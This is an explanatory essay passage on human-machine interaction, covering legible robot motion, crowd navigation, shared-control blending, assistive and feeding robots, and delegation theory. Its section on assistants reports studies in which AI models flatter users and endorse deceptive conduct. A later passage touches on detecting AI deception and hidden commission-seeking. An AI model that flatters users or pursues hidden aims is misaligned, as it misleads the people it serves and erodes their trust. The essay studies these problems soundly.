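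The movement people expect from a robot may not be the one that shows its goal most clearly. Suppose a robot reaches straight for the right-hand one of two neighbouring cups. People who knew its goal would expect this movement, but for most of the way the hand could be heading for either cup. If the hand swings out to the right first, the movement looks odd but leaves little doubt about which cup the robot will take.

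The mathematical model assumes that observers expect a robot to be efficient. Let the robot start at S and reach a point Q along a path ξ. The probability that an observer assigns to a goal G is then

P(G | ξ) = (1/Z) · [exp(−C(ξ) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))] · P(G).

Here C(ξ) is the cost of the path so far, and V_G(Q) and V_G(S) are the lowest possible costs of reaching the goal from Q and from the start S. P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved, and Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. A goal becomes more probable when the path so far looks like an efficient start towards it.

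Take two cups, A and B, that are equally likely and equally far from the start, and let cost be distance. The path so far has the same cost whichever cup the robot wants, so only the remaining distances matter:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_B(Q) − V_A(Q))).

If the robot reaches directly for A and is now 5 units from A and 5.5 from B, the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.62. Few people would act on a probability that low. If it takes a longer, curved path that leaves it 5 units from A but 7 from B, the probability is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 0.88. The remaining distance to A is the same, but the observer can be much surer where the robot is going.

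A planner for predictable motion minimises the total cost C. A planner for legible motion instead maximises a weighted average of the probability of the true goal over the whole movement,

∫ P(G | ξ up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt,

where the weight f(t) is larger near the beginning, when the information is most useful.

The inefficiency of the path so far cancels out of this score, so the imagined observer never finds a detour strange, and a planner could keep raising the score by swinging wider and wider. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how surprising the path could be. Exaggeration within the limit made the goal easier for people to read, but motion beyond it confused them and made them significantly less confident that they knew the robot's intent. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) still describes the same trade-off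 between the two properties.

### Whether legible motion makes joint work faster

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015) with 18 people who filled tea orders alongside a two-armed robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Everyone worked with three kinds of motion. Functional motion reached the cup without hitting anything but wandered on the way, predictable motion was efficient, and legible motion exaggerated its direction. All the movements took the same time, so any gain had to come from the person. The main comparison used an order in which the two possible cups stood close together and farther from the robot.

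Legible motion cut the time people took to identify the cup by 33% compared with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 participants identified it sooner. The total time to put the last ingredient on the tray did not differ significantly (p = .27), although 15 of the 18 finished sooner with legible motion. In video recordings, some people guessed the cup early and then looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had saved. When the cups stood far apart, the two kinds of motion worked equally well. Twelve participants preferred legible motion overall.

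Readable goals therefore improved coordination and satisfaction more clearly than they improved task speed. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reports that earlier studies found legible motion can make people feel safer and more comfortable, but the tea-makers felt about equally safe with predictable and legible motion. The tea-making experiment also did not test recovery from failure, because it was designed to avoid other robot errors.

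Surprisingly, participants also tended to rate legible motion as more predictable, and some called the efficient path inefficient. When 16 other people watched videos without having to coordinate with the robot, they chose the efficient motion as the better match for their expectations about 70% of the time. People who found a movement helpful seem to have decided afterwards that it was the natural one. This complicates Shneiderman's case for predictable interfaces, because users who call a system predictable may mean that they can tell what it is trying to do.

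### The polite walker and the freezing robot

The tea-making robot made its goal clear without resisting anyone, so people can recognise a machine's goals without resistance. Müller is inconsistent on this point. He calls resistance "one typical way" to recognise another agent's goals, but his thesis is that successful interaction requires it.

His main example is the corridor, where he expects more collisions with a "super-polite" walker than with a bullish one. But the bullish walker, unlike the polite one, commits to a course early and also refuses to give way. A walker can commit early and still be polite, for example by stepping firmly to the left from ten metres away. A rule such as "keep right" would also work, without either walker having to guess the other's intentions.

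Robots that move through crowds provide a better test. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot stops or makes needless detours because its planning software classifies every way forward as unsafe. The problem arises when the software predicts people's movements as though the robot were not there. If five people walk towards the robot side by side, the software predicts that they will all keep going straight and finds no gap, but they would probably move apart to let it through.

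In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), Trautman, Ma and colleagues had a robot predict its own path and everyone else's together, giving more weight to combinations in which they all made room for one another. They asked whether such a robot could encourage people to cooperate and whether that would help it get through. A fuller account, published under the same title in 2015, covered 488 runs through real crowds. At densities approaching 0.8 people per square metre, the best cooperative version did about as well as a human operator steering the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

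Müller is therefore right that an agent can be too deferential. But the successful robot adjusted its path to people as well as relying on them to adjust to it, so it was hardly aggressive. The experiments measured safety and progress through the crowd, so they do not show whether pedestrians understood the robot's goals or liked having it there.

*Frozone* (2020) took a more polite approach to the same problem. Its robot works out where it might freeze and get in pedestrians' way, then turns aside before reaching that zone. It froze less often than robots using existing methods and was friendlier to pedestrians, but it could not rule out freezing unless they cooperated. Giving way can thus work well if the robot does it early, and the over-polite walker's mistake may be changing course too late and too often.

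### Assertive driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, faced a version of the corridor problem in traffic. Its cars had a reputation for excessive caution. In 2025 the company made them "confidently assertive", as one of its managers told *The Wall Street Journal*, which compared their new style to that of New York taxi drivers. Waymo said that overly passive cars disrupted the traffic around them. This is similar to Müller's reasoning, but a driver who misreads a car at a junction risks much more than a bump in a corridor.

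Complaints and incidents followed. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn, but there was no driver to ticket. The following month, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Schools in Austin reported a series of similar cases, and in December Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 cars. These incidents do not show that the assertive style was to blame, because a car can also pass a stopped school bus if it fails to recognise the situation. Judging the style fairly would require comparing the same cars in similar traffic before and after the change, and examining their wider safety record.

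The incidents do show that assertiveness stops being useful when the other person is not negotiating. Two drivers merging into one lane can each slow down or speed up, so it helps if one makes the first move. But a child may simply step out from behind a bus. The law requires drivers to stop for the bus so that the child's safety does not depend on anyone reading anyone else's intentions.

### Assistants that disagree

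An AI assistant can resist its user by disagreeing. Many assistants tend to do the opposite and tell users what they want to hear, which is known as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

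They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model were more convinced afterward that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Such conflicts have no objectively correct answer, so the experiment cannot show that any particular person judged wrongly. But a model that endorses people's conduct so readily seems unlikely to help them judge it.

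*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, mostly about political topics. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with chatbots that challenged them did the reverse. People still preferred the agreeable chatbots, which they saw as unbiased, and considered the disagreeable ones highly biased.

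This result partly supports Müller, since resistance drew attention to the system's aims. Both kinds of chatbot were following instructions about how to treat the user's opinion, but people noticed a slant only in the kind that pushed back. But noticing the slant made people like the system less, and it didn't help them notice the slant in the chatbot that agreed with them. The experiments also don't show whether the disagreeable chatbots made anyone's opinions more accurate, since a moderate opinion can be wrong too.

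In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a task with a correct answer, a version of a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them. Many guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and test it with 8, 10, 12, which fits. In the classic puzzle the rule is only that the numbers increase, so every example chosen to fit the guess makes the person more confident without bringing them closer to the rule.

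An assistant that picks examples to suit the user's guess has the same effect. Among the 557 participants, an ordinary language model hindered discovery of the rule and inflated confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. When the examples came from the true rule regardless of the user's guess, people discovered the rule five times as often, without the assistant having to argue with them.

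Users can therefore prefer a system that leads to worse decisions, and a company that relies on their preferences may build that system. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback.

### Goals that are not there

Müller claims that even slight resistance from a computer suggests goals to its users, who then know how to interact with it. The tea-making experiment provides good evidence against the claim that they know how to interact with it. The wandering functional motion came from a planner that searches for a path partly at random, and Dragan and colleagues picked its least legible paths. Some participants still saw a purpose in the motion. They thought the robot was searching, that it was playing with them, or that it had "a mind of its own, along with its own agenda".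 One felt the robot had tricked them.

The goals these people had seen were fictitious and did not help them find the cup. Predictable motion gave them far less to puzzle over and let them identify the cup significantly sooner. Müller himself writes that recognising an agent as intelligent means recognising that it has goals, but not necessarily which ones. To pass someone in a corridor, though, people need to know which side the other person will take, not just that they are going somewhere.

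He also mentions Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines whose sensors connect directly to their motors and whose movements can look purposeful and alive. He takes them as a sign of how little a machine needs before people treat it as having goals, but they also suggest how easily people can be wrong about that.

More careful observation does not always reveal a system's goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that to infer what an agent wants from what it does, an observer needs to know what it believes, and vice versa. With AI systems, both are often uncertain. If an assistant recommends an expensive hotel, it may have misjudged the user's budget or may be favouring hotels that pay a commission. The user could learn more by stating the budget and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

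People can also make the opposite mistake and take a deliberate act for a malfunction. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), participants read ironic remarks that came from a person or an AI companion. They were less likely to treat the AI's remarks as deliberate and more likely to think it had misunderstood the context. Irony is a special case, but users could also mistake an assistant's objection for a glitch, and would then simply repeat the instruction.

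### Useful resistance and obstruction

Resistance can make a machine's goal clear and still leave the user worse off. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription fits Müller's description well, because it resists what the user is trying to do and its goal of keeping the user's money is obvious, but it is not a good collaborator. Designers therefore need another way to tell when resistance helps.

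A machine's resistance should give the user information. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), which covers robots that infer a user's goal and help with it, scores a robot's action by comparing its likelihood under the inferred goal with its likelihood under the strongest rival goal. The same reasoning applies to objections. Suppose that one in five of a user's plans is bad, and that an assistant objects to 80% of the bad plans and 10% of the good ones. When it objects, the chance that the plan is bad rises from 20% to about 67%, high enough to justify a second look. If it objects to 80% of all plans, the chance stays at 20% and the user learns to click past the warning.

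When a program objects, it should also give a reason that the user can check. "This connection leaves you 25 minutes, and the airport recommends 40" gives a traveller something to act on, while "Are you sure?" does not. A stated reason also makes the traveller less likely to misjudge why the program objected, because they no longer have to guess whether it is cautious, broken or trying to sell a more expensive ticket.

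Once the traveller has understood the risk and chosen the tight connection anyway, further resistance only gets in the way. Resistance can still be justified when other people would bear the harm, as when a driver wants to pass a school bus. Whether a system should resist also depends on whom it works for. The shop's agent should have refused customers discounts it had no reason to give, even if this frustrated them, as long as the shop's owner could see why it refused and overrule it.

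## Shared control: person and machine acting at the same time

In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same task at the same time, whereas an assistant that objects to a tight flight connection does so before or after the user acts. The system combines the person's and the machine's inputs. For example, someone with a tremor might steer a robot arm towards a glass with a joystick while software filters out the shaking and straightens the arm's path. The user gives up some direct control over each movement but keeps steering.

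Shared control differs from ordinary teamwork because the person and the machine move the same arm. It also differs from full autonomy, where the user doesn't need to steer, and from taking turns, as when a user points to an object on a screen and a robot then fetches it. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* classes brain-controlled robots in which a particular mental state triggers a pre-programmed movement as one kind of shared control. But the user contributes nothing once the movement has started, so this is closer to taking turns.

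### Blending two inputs

Shared control goes back at least to 1963, when the engineer Raymond Goertz proposed mechanical arms for handling radioactive material that could turn a crank even if the operator's movements were imprecise. Engineers have since built it in many ways, and Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that these fit a single pattern. The machine infers the user's goal, works out what it would do to reach that goal, and blends its own action with the user's:

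u = (1 − a)·u_human + a·u_machine.

Here a is the machine's share of control, a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the user has direct control, and at 1 the machine alone determines the movement. The share can change during the movement. Some robots make small corrections to the user's input throughout, while others give the user direct control until the gripper is close to an object and then complete the grasp.

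Suppose the target lies directly to the right, in the direction (1, 0), but the user's hand shakes and the input comes out as (0.8, 0.6), about 37 degrees too high. If the machine infers the right goal and has a share of 0.5, the blend is (0.9, 0.3), which halves the angular error. If the machine has instead inferred a goal straight below, in the direction (0, −1), the blend is (0.4, −0.2). The arm now heads below the target and approaches it at half the speed it would have had without help. A larger share makes the help better when the machine is right and much worse when it is wrong:

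| Machine's share | Inferred goal | Resulting movement | Degrees off course | Progress towards target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none needed | (0.8, 0.6) | 37 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | right | (0.9, 0.3) | 18 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | wrong | (0.4, −0.2) | 27 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | right | (0.96, 0.12) | 7 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | wrong | (0.16, −0.68) | 77 | 0.16 |

The machine could even cancel the user's input. At a share of 0.5, it would stop the arm by pushing equally hard in the opposite direction. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the user can always find some input that moves the arm again, unless the machine exactly opposes everything the user might do or takes full control and stays still. This guarantee is weak because the arm may still be hard to steer to the right place.

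### Inferring the goal

The simplest way to infer a user's goal is to pick the object nearest the hand. This often fails early in a movement, because the hand may still be closer to another object. A better method also considers where the hand started. With this method, the machine infers the user's goal by the same reasoning a person uses to infer a robot's goal from legible motion.

Suppose a hand starts 3 units from a cup and 6 from a bottle, then moves 2 units straight toward the bottle. It is now 2.5 units from the cup and 4 from the bottle, so the simple method picks the cup because it is still nearer. But reaching the cup by this route would take at least 4.5 units of movement instead of 3, while the route to the bottle is still the shortest possible. If the two objects were equally likely at the start, and each unit of detour makes a goal less likely by a factor of e, the probability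 that the person wants the bottle is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82.

Dragan and Srinivasa compared the two methods on recordings of people steering a robot towards the farther of two objects. The method that used the starting point identified the right object for significantly more of each movement. Always having the farther object as the target put the simple method at a disadvantage, but they estimated that it would still have done worse if the nearer object had been the target half the time.

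A system that remembers where a movement started can still misjudge the user's goal. If one object is directly behind another, a small wobble makes the farther one seem the more likely target. Some users also moved the robot's arm one joint at a time, so its path did not look like an efficient route to any object.

The machine's help also changes the person's movements, which the machine uses to infer their goal. People steered less precisely when the robot gave strong assistance, and this made their goals harder to infer. A robot that takes over early therefore has poorer evidence about whether taking over was right.

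### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending usually requires the machine to pick the most likely goal first. If one goal has a probability of 55% and another 45%, the machine may act as though the first were certain. Designers can give the machine less control when no goal is clearly the most likely, but then it helps little at the start of a movement, even if the user needs help there.

Javdani and colleagues developed an alternative in which the machine keeps all the possible goals in play. It chooses the action m that minimises the expected cost of finishing the task,

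Σ P(G)·C_G(m),

where P(G) is the current probability of each goal G, and C_G(m) is the cost of reaching that goal if the machine takes action m now. Each new movement by the user updates the probabilities.

Two cups sit on a table, one ahead of the hand and to the right, in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the other ahead and to the left, in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). If the goal is to minimize the expected distance to the cup the user wants, the best small step is along the average of the two directions, weighted by the probability that the user wants each cup. With equal probabilities this is (0, 0.8), or straight ahead, which brings the hand closer to both cups. At 55% for the right-hand cup it is (0.06, 0.8), still almost straight ahead, and at 90% it is (0.48, 0.8). A machine that headed straight for the more likely cup at 55% would already be pulling hard to the right, and a user who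 wanted the other cup would have to steer against it.

The method helps most when the possible goals call for similar actions. If one cup were directly to the left and the other directly to the right, the average would be close to zero and the machine would wait for the user to make the choice clear. The practical version also assumes that the uncertainty will soon resolve itself, so the machine does not deliberately move to reveal what the user wants. Dragan and Srinivasa suggested such information-gathering movements as a possible improvement.

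### Haptic shared control

In all these methods, software alters the user's command before it reaches the robot, so the user may not notice the machine's contribution. Some people in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment did not realise that the robot had taken over, because it was moving as they intended. Haptic shared control lets the person feel the machine's contribution. The machine applies a force to the steering wheel or joystick that the person is holding, and the person and machine together determine how it moves.

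The force can work like a spring. If θ is the current angle of a steering wheel and θ_machine is the angle the software has chosen, the turning force on the wheel is

T = k·(θ_machine − θ),

where k is the stiffness of the spring. Suppose the software would turn the wheel 10 degrees to the right and the driver is holding it straight. With a stiffness of 0.1 newton metres per degree, the driver feels a pull of 1 newton metre, a light nudge. With a stiffness of 0.5, the pull is 5 newton metres, and holding the wheel straight takes some effort. The driver can give way or push back, and does not need to look at a display to know that the software disagrees.

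This is close to what Müller meant by resistance, since the machine physically pushes against the user's action and so reveals a goal. But a driver who feels a pull to the left can tell only which way the software is steering, not why. The reason could be a cyclist on the right or a misread lane marking. If the software is wrong, the driver has to work against it.

Frank Flemisch and colleagues suggested in 2003 that cars and their drivers could work together like a horse and its rider. The rider chooses where to go, while the horse watches its footing and avoids trees, and each can feel what the other is about to do. The rider directs the horse closely on a tight rein, but only corrects it on a loose one, letting it find its own way. Loosening the rein is like raising the machine's share in the blending formula, and the rider can do it gradually, without stopping or handing over completely.

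In *Horse, Butler or Elevator?*, Strömberg, Pettersson and Ju (2018) gave the horse metaphor and others to 27 people in three workshops on the design of automated cars. The group that chose the horse imagined a car that would hint at a better route by changing how it drove, and that the user could control "by just doing a small thing". Another group invented a "Snarky Car" whose steering wheel would spin away from a driver who was unfit to drive. Both cars communicate through movement, but only the first lets the driver overrule it. Participants acted out these ideas with chairs and cardboard, so the workshops don't show how either car would perform. The paper also notes that none of the metaphors previously proposed for automated vehicles had caught on.

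### When people accept strong assistance

The blending formula suggests that the machine's best share of control depends on how often it is right. Dragan and Srinivasa tested this with eight students, who moved their arms to steer a robot towards an object on a table. The robot had two modes of assistance. In the timid mode, the robot's share grew with its confidence but never reached full control. In the aggressive mode, it took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Confidence depended only on distance, and rose as the hand approached the object the robot predicted the student wanted.

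Each student used both modes on four tasks. The object was either easy to reach or at the limit of what the interface allowed, and the robot started out heading for either the right object or the wrong one. If it started toward the wrong one, it switched only once the student's hand was closer to the right one.

When the object was hard to reach and the robot was right, every student finished faster with aggressive assistance. When the robot was wrong, timid assistance was significantly faster. The two modes took about the same time when the object was easy to reach and the robot was right. Over all the tasks, aggressive assistance took 19.4 seconds longer, but only because the experiment made the robot wrong half the time. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive assistance would be faster overall if the robot were wrong less than 16% of the time. This implies that each mistake added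 about five times as much time as each correct inference saved. The 16% figure comes from eight people and two objects, so it would not apply to a different robot or kitchen.

Preferences mostly followed speed (a correlation of 0.66). When the robot had the right goal on easy tasks, however, opinions were split, and some students preferred timid assistance even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others disliked aggressive assistance toward the wrong goal more than the lost time would explain. Dragan and Srinivasa report in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* that students who had seen the robot make a mistake stopped trusting the aggressive mode and could not tell from its motion whether it was right. One participant thought assistance was good "if you can tell that [the robot] is doing the right thing".

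The experiment also covers recovery from the robot's errors, which many trials of assistance leave out. When the robot moved aggressively towards the wrong object, students quickly steered against it, which lowered its confidence and gave them back control. They could recover because they were already steering and noticed the error at once, and because the robot treated their opposition as evidence. A user who had clicked on an object and looked away would not have noticed the error at once or given the robot any opposing input.

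Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded that the machine's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself, its confidence in the user, and the particular user. Adapting to the particular user is the hardest to build in, since the students who disagreed about the easy tasks had all experienced much the same performance.

### Assistive arms

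In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) studied ten people with spinal cord injuries. Unlike students in a laboratory, almost none of them could pick up any of the test objects by themselves, so an assistive robotic arm could make a practical difference to them. They practised with the arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks, fetching six everyday objects from a high shelf and a low one.

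Kim and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of two modes. In the manual mode, the user gave separate commands to move the gripper in any direction and to rotate it. In the autonomous mode, the user clicked on an object in a camera image and the arm moved to it and grasped it. The study compares direct control with taking turns, so neither mode blends the user's control with the machine's, but it shows what happens when an arm takes over most of the movement.

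The autonomous mode required far less effort. *Clinical Activities*, from the Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF, reports that its effect on speed depended on the task. The autonomous group was significantly faster on the low shelf, where the gripper blocked manual users' view, but the groups took about the same time on the high shelf. The manual group became quicker with practice, and by the end of the three weeks the two modes had comparable completion times overall.

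Users' satisfaction did not show a matching improvement. Kim, Hazlett and colleagues measured it in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* with a questionnaire about the arm's effect on users' lives, scored from −3 to +3. The manual group averaged 2.19 and the autonomous group 2.00. In interviews, users said they could benefit from the arm's autonomy but liked being in charge in the manual mode.

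This result is weak evidence that users prefer manual control, although people often cite it for that claim. The difference of 0.19 is small compared with the autonomous group's standard deviation of 0.67, and Kim and colleagues reported no test of whether it was due to chance. The autonomous group scored higher on self-esteem, by 1.90 to 1.70. Each person was assigned to only one mode, so the scores do not show which mode anyone would have chosen after trying both. Both groups were very positive about the arm, perhaps because either mode let them do something they otherwise could not.

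A second pattern may matter more for design. Needing more clicks was strongly associated with lower satisfaction in the autonomous group (a correlation of −0.90) but only weakly in the manual group (−0.30). Users seem to have forgiven their own mistakes more readily than the machine's. The groups were small, so this needs confirmation, but it fits the strong reactions of the students in Dragan and Srinivasa's study to a robot that was confidently wrong.

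Dragan and Srinivasa suggested that studies of assistance disagree because their tasks differ in difficulty. People would then want strong help with hard tasks and be divided about easy ones. An earlier experiment by You and Hauser had found that users facing a complex problem in a simulated environment preferred to click on a goal and let the robot do the rest. The explanation is plausible but only partly fits the arm study, in which autonomy saved time on the hard tasks but satisfaction was no higher. The questionnaire asked about the arm as a whole, so users may have felt differently about the two shelves without the results showing it.

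### Robots that feed people

Eating is a good test of whether people want a robot to have more autonomy, because it is intimate and frequent, and mistakes are unpleasant. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) invited ten people with limited mobility to eat fruit from a fork held by a robot arm. Each meal involved three decisions: how to spear the fruit, when to bring it to the mouth and at what angle to offer it. In the low-autonomy version, the user made all three. In the other versions, the robot made one of them, sometimes with a planned error from which it recovered after one attempt. Eight more people watched videos of an actor using the system.

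The experiment found no statistically significant difference in how people rated the levels of autonomy. Participants agreed that the low-autonomy version took more effort than a fully autonomous one they had tried earlier, but automating a single decision did not noticeably reduce the effort. They tended to prefer making the decisions themselves over having a robot that made mistakes. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real preference.

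The differences between people were clearer. Those with more severe impairments gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about control and effort, and on average across all the questions about autonomy. One participant complained, "I didn't like having it do step by step," and wanted to give a single command. Another favoured autonomy for most things, but wanted the robot to ask how to proceed after a failure. On average, participants said they would accept errors about 30% of the time in picking up food and about 25% of the time in bringing it to the mouth. These figures are well above the 16% break-even point for aggressive assistance, probably because participants were judging what they would put up with to eat independently, rather than which mode is quicker.

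Even the low-autonomy version left the movements to the robot. One participant had access to an arm without autonomous features and estimated that it would take him about 45 minutes to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth. The average trial with the feeding robot took a minute and a half. Controlling the arm directly would have made a meal almost impossible, so people who wanted control were asking to decide how and when to eat, not to steer the fork themselves.

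The possible harm also affects how much control people want. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), participants ranked robots with different levels of autonomy for household tasks. They gave significantly more weight to their own control when the risks were high, as when the robot was preparing a snack for a child with allergies. A feeding robot wastes only a few seconds if it mishandles a strawberry, but it could do serious harm if it chose the wrong food. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) describes newer feeding robots that respond to natural cues such as chewing, to try to reduce users' effort without removing their control.

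### AI copilots for brain signals

Shared control helps most when the user's own signal is very noisy. A brain-computer interface translates brain activity into commands for a cursor or robot. Electrodes on the scalp are safer than implanted ones, which require surgery, but their signal is less clear and less reliable. *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (UCLA Samueli, 2025) describes a scalp-based interface to which engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, added an AI copilot. A decoder turned the brain signals into movements, while a camera-based AI system inferred what the user was trying to do and helped guide the cursor or robotic arm.

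Four people tried the copilot, three without motor impairments and one who was paralysed from the waist down. In one task they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other they used a robot arm to move four blocks to designated places. Everyone did better with the copilot. The paralysed participant moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with its help and could not finish without it.

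The same participant's rate of hitting targets with the cursor was 3.9 times higher with the copilot, according to the paper's abstract, as quoted in Special Education Today. The publisher's press release, in Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, also applies the "almost four times" figure to operating the robot arm. That cannot be right, because the participant could not do the robot arm task at all without the copilot, so there is no baseline to multiply. Going from failure to success is arguably the more important result, although it comes from one person.

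A higher success rate does not by itself show that the user is in control. A copilot that steers the cursor to the nearest target, whatever the brain signal, will still hit the right one some of the time. Researchers could check for this by feeding the copilot random signals and counting how often it succeeds, which should be rarely if the copilot is a good one. They could also ask users to switch targets halfway through a movement, which a good copilot would let them do.

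A prosthetic hand raises the same issue. Its wearer could control when it grips with muscle signals, while software used fingertip sensors to fit each finger to the object. The wearer would no longer have to watch the fingers close around a paper cup. But the hand would still have to open when the wearer wanted to let go, even if its sensors indicated that the cup would fall.

Sharing control becomes harder still with more than one person, because the machine has to work out whose goal a movement serves as well as what the goal is. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) considers systems in which several people and several robots work together on everyday tasks.

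### Where the outcomes come apart

In these experiments, performance and satisfaction both improved most clearly when people were struggling with a task and the machine had correct information about their goal. Both declined when a machine took over and was wrong. When people could manage well enough alone, their satisfaction depended more on who was in control, and some accepted a slightly slower robot to keep control themselves.

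Reducing users' effort did not reliably make them more satisfied. The autonomous assistive arm saved its users a great deal of work, but they were not measurably happier than the manual group, and people using the feeding robot did not clearly prefer the versions that made a decision for them. One reason may be that click counts don't separate unwanted work from choices that are part of the activity, such as deciding when to take the next bite of a meal.

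## Delegation: when handing over discretion beats giving orders

People who let the feeding robot decide how to spear the fruit delegated a decision as well as a movement. The more discretion a person gives along with a task, the more they delegate. A traveller who tells an agent to book seat 14 on the 9:00 train to Leeds delegates very little. One who asks the agent to get them to Leeds for a one o'clock meeting also delegates the choice of train, fare and seat.

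Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, call these extremes closed and open delegation. Most requests fall somewhere in between. Discretion can extend to timing, as when the traveller asks the agent to buy the ticket when it judges the price to be good. It can also extend to checking the booking, which the traveller may do, give to someone else, leave to the agent or skip.

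Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that people delegate openly for reasons other than saving effort. Often they can't specify a task completely, because doing it well takes local, up-to-date knowledge. A traveller giving instructions in the evening does not know which trains will be running in the morning. Müller starts from the same point in arguing for autonomous robots.

### Literal help and help that goes further

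An agent with discretion can help in ways the user did not ask for. Suppose the traveller asks for a ticket on the 9:00 train, and the agent knows about the meeting in Leeds. Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory distinguishes several things it might do:

- **Literal help:** The agent books the 9:00 train and does nothing else.
- **Overhelp:** The agent books the 9:00 train and also a taxi from the station to the meeting. It adds to the traveller's plan without changing it.
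- **Critical help:** The agent finds that the 9:00 train is not running and books the 8:30 instead. It departs from the request but still gets the traveller to Leeds.
- **Hyper-critical help:** The agent learns that the meeting has moved online and books no train. It abandons both the requested action and the trip, because the traveller's real interest was in attending the meeting.

To give more than literal help, the agent must know something about why the traveller wants the ticket. Such help can also cause what Falcone and Castelfranchi call collaborative conflicts, in which the user objects to something the agent did to help. For example, a colleague may have planned to join the 9:00 train further down the line. The traveller may know that the 8:30 is a slow train that arrives too late, or may never have given the agent permission to change bookings.

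Falcone and Castelfranchi expect people to settle most of these conflicts quickly, since the agent is trying to help and its user usually expects some initiative. They offer no experiment to support this. They also accept that a more intelligent and autonomous agent is more likely to do something its user did not expect. The user can easily cancel an unwanted taxi but would lose money on an unwanted non-refundable ticket.

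### Why a user might yield control to a biased agent

Falcone and Castelfranchi deliberately leave out agents that have goals of their own, a case economists have studied closely. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) asked when people should let a better-informed agent decide, rather than ask its advice and decide themselves. Dessein built on Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of advice from someone with an interest in the outcome.

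Suppose a client needs a hotel in an unfamiliar city, and a travel agent knows every hotel there. Hotels lie on a scale of luxury, and the best one for the client, x, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent knows x but prefers a hotel b higher, at x + b. The client's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen hotel and x.

If the client delegates, the agent books x + b and the loss is always b², which is 0.01 when b = 0.1. If the client decides without any information, the best choice is the middle of the scale, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

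Asking the agent for x and then choosing seems better than either, but the agent has a reason to exaggerate. If the client believed every number, the agent would report x + b. If the client subtracted b, the agent would add more. Only vague reports can be believed. With b = 0.1, the most informative arrangement has two messages. The agent says "modest" if x is below 0.3 and "comfortable" if it is above, and the client books the middle of the range, at 0.15 or 0.65. When x is exactly 0.3, the agent would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two bookings, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong message. The client's average loss is

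(0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12 ≈ 0.031,

about three times the cost of delegating.

With b = 0.3, the client can't believe any report, and delegating costs 0.09, slightly more than deciding alone. Delegation stops paying when b exceeds about 0.29. A limit on the agent's discretion changes this. Suppose the client lets the agent choose freely up to a cap of 1 − b, so that a more biased agent gets a lower cap. The average loss falls to b² − 4b³/3, which makes delegation worthwhile even at b = 0.3:

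| What the client does | Loss if b = 0.1 | Loss if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Decides without information | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Decides after the agent's report | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Delegates | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Delegates with a cap | 0.009 | 0.054 |

In the last row, the client gives up direct control but still sets the limits, as sellers did when they gave Kasbah a lowest price.

Dessein concludes that people should delegate as long as the conflict of interest is small compared with their own uncertainty. If the client knew that the best hotel lay within a range only 0.2 wide, choosing the middle of that range would give an average loss of about 0.003. Delegating freely to the agent with b = 0.1 would then be a mistake.

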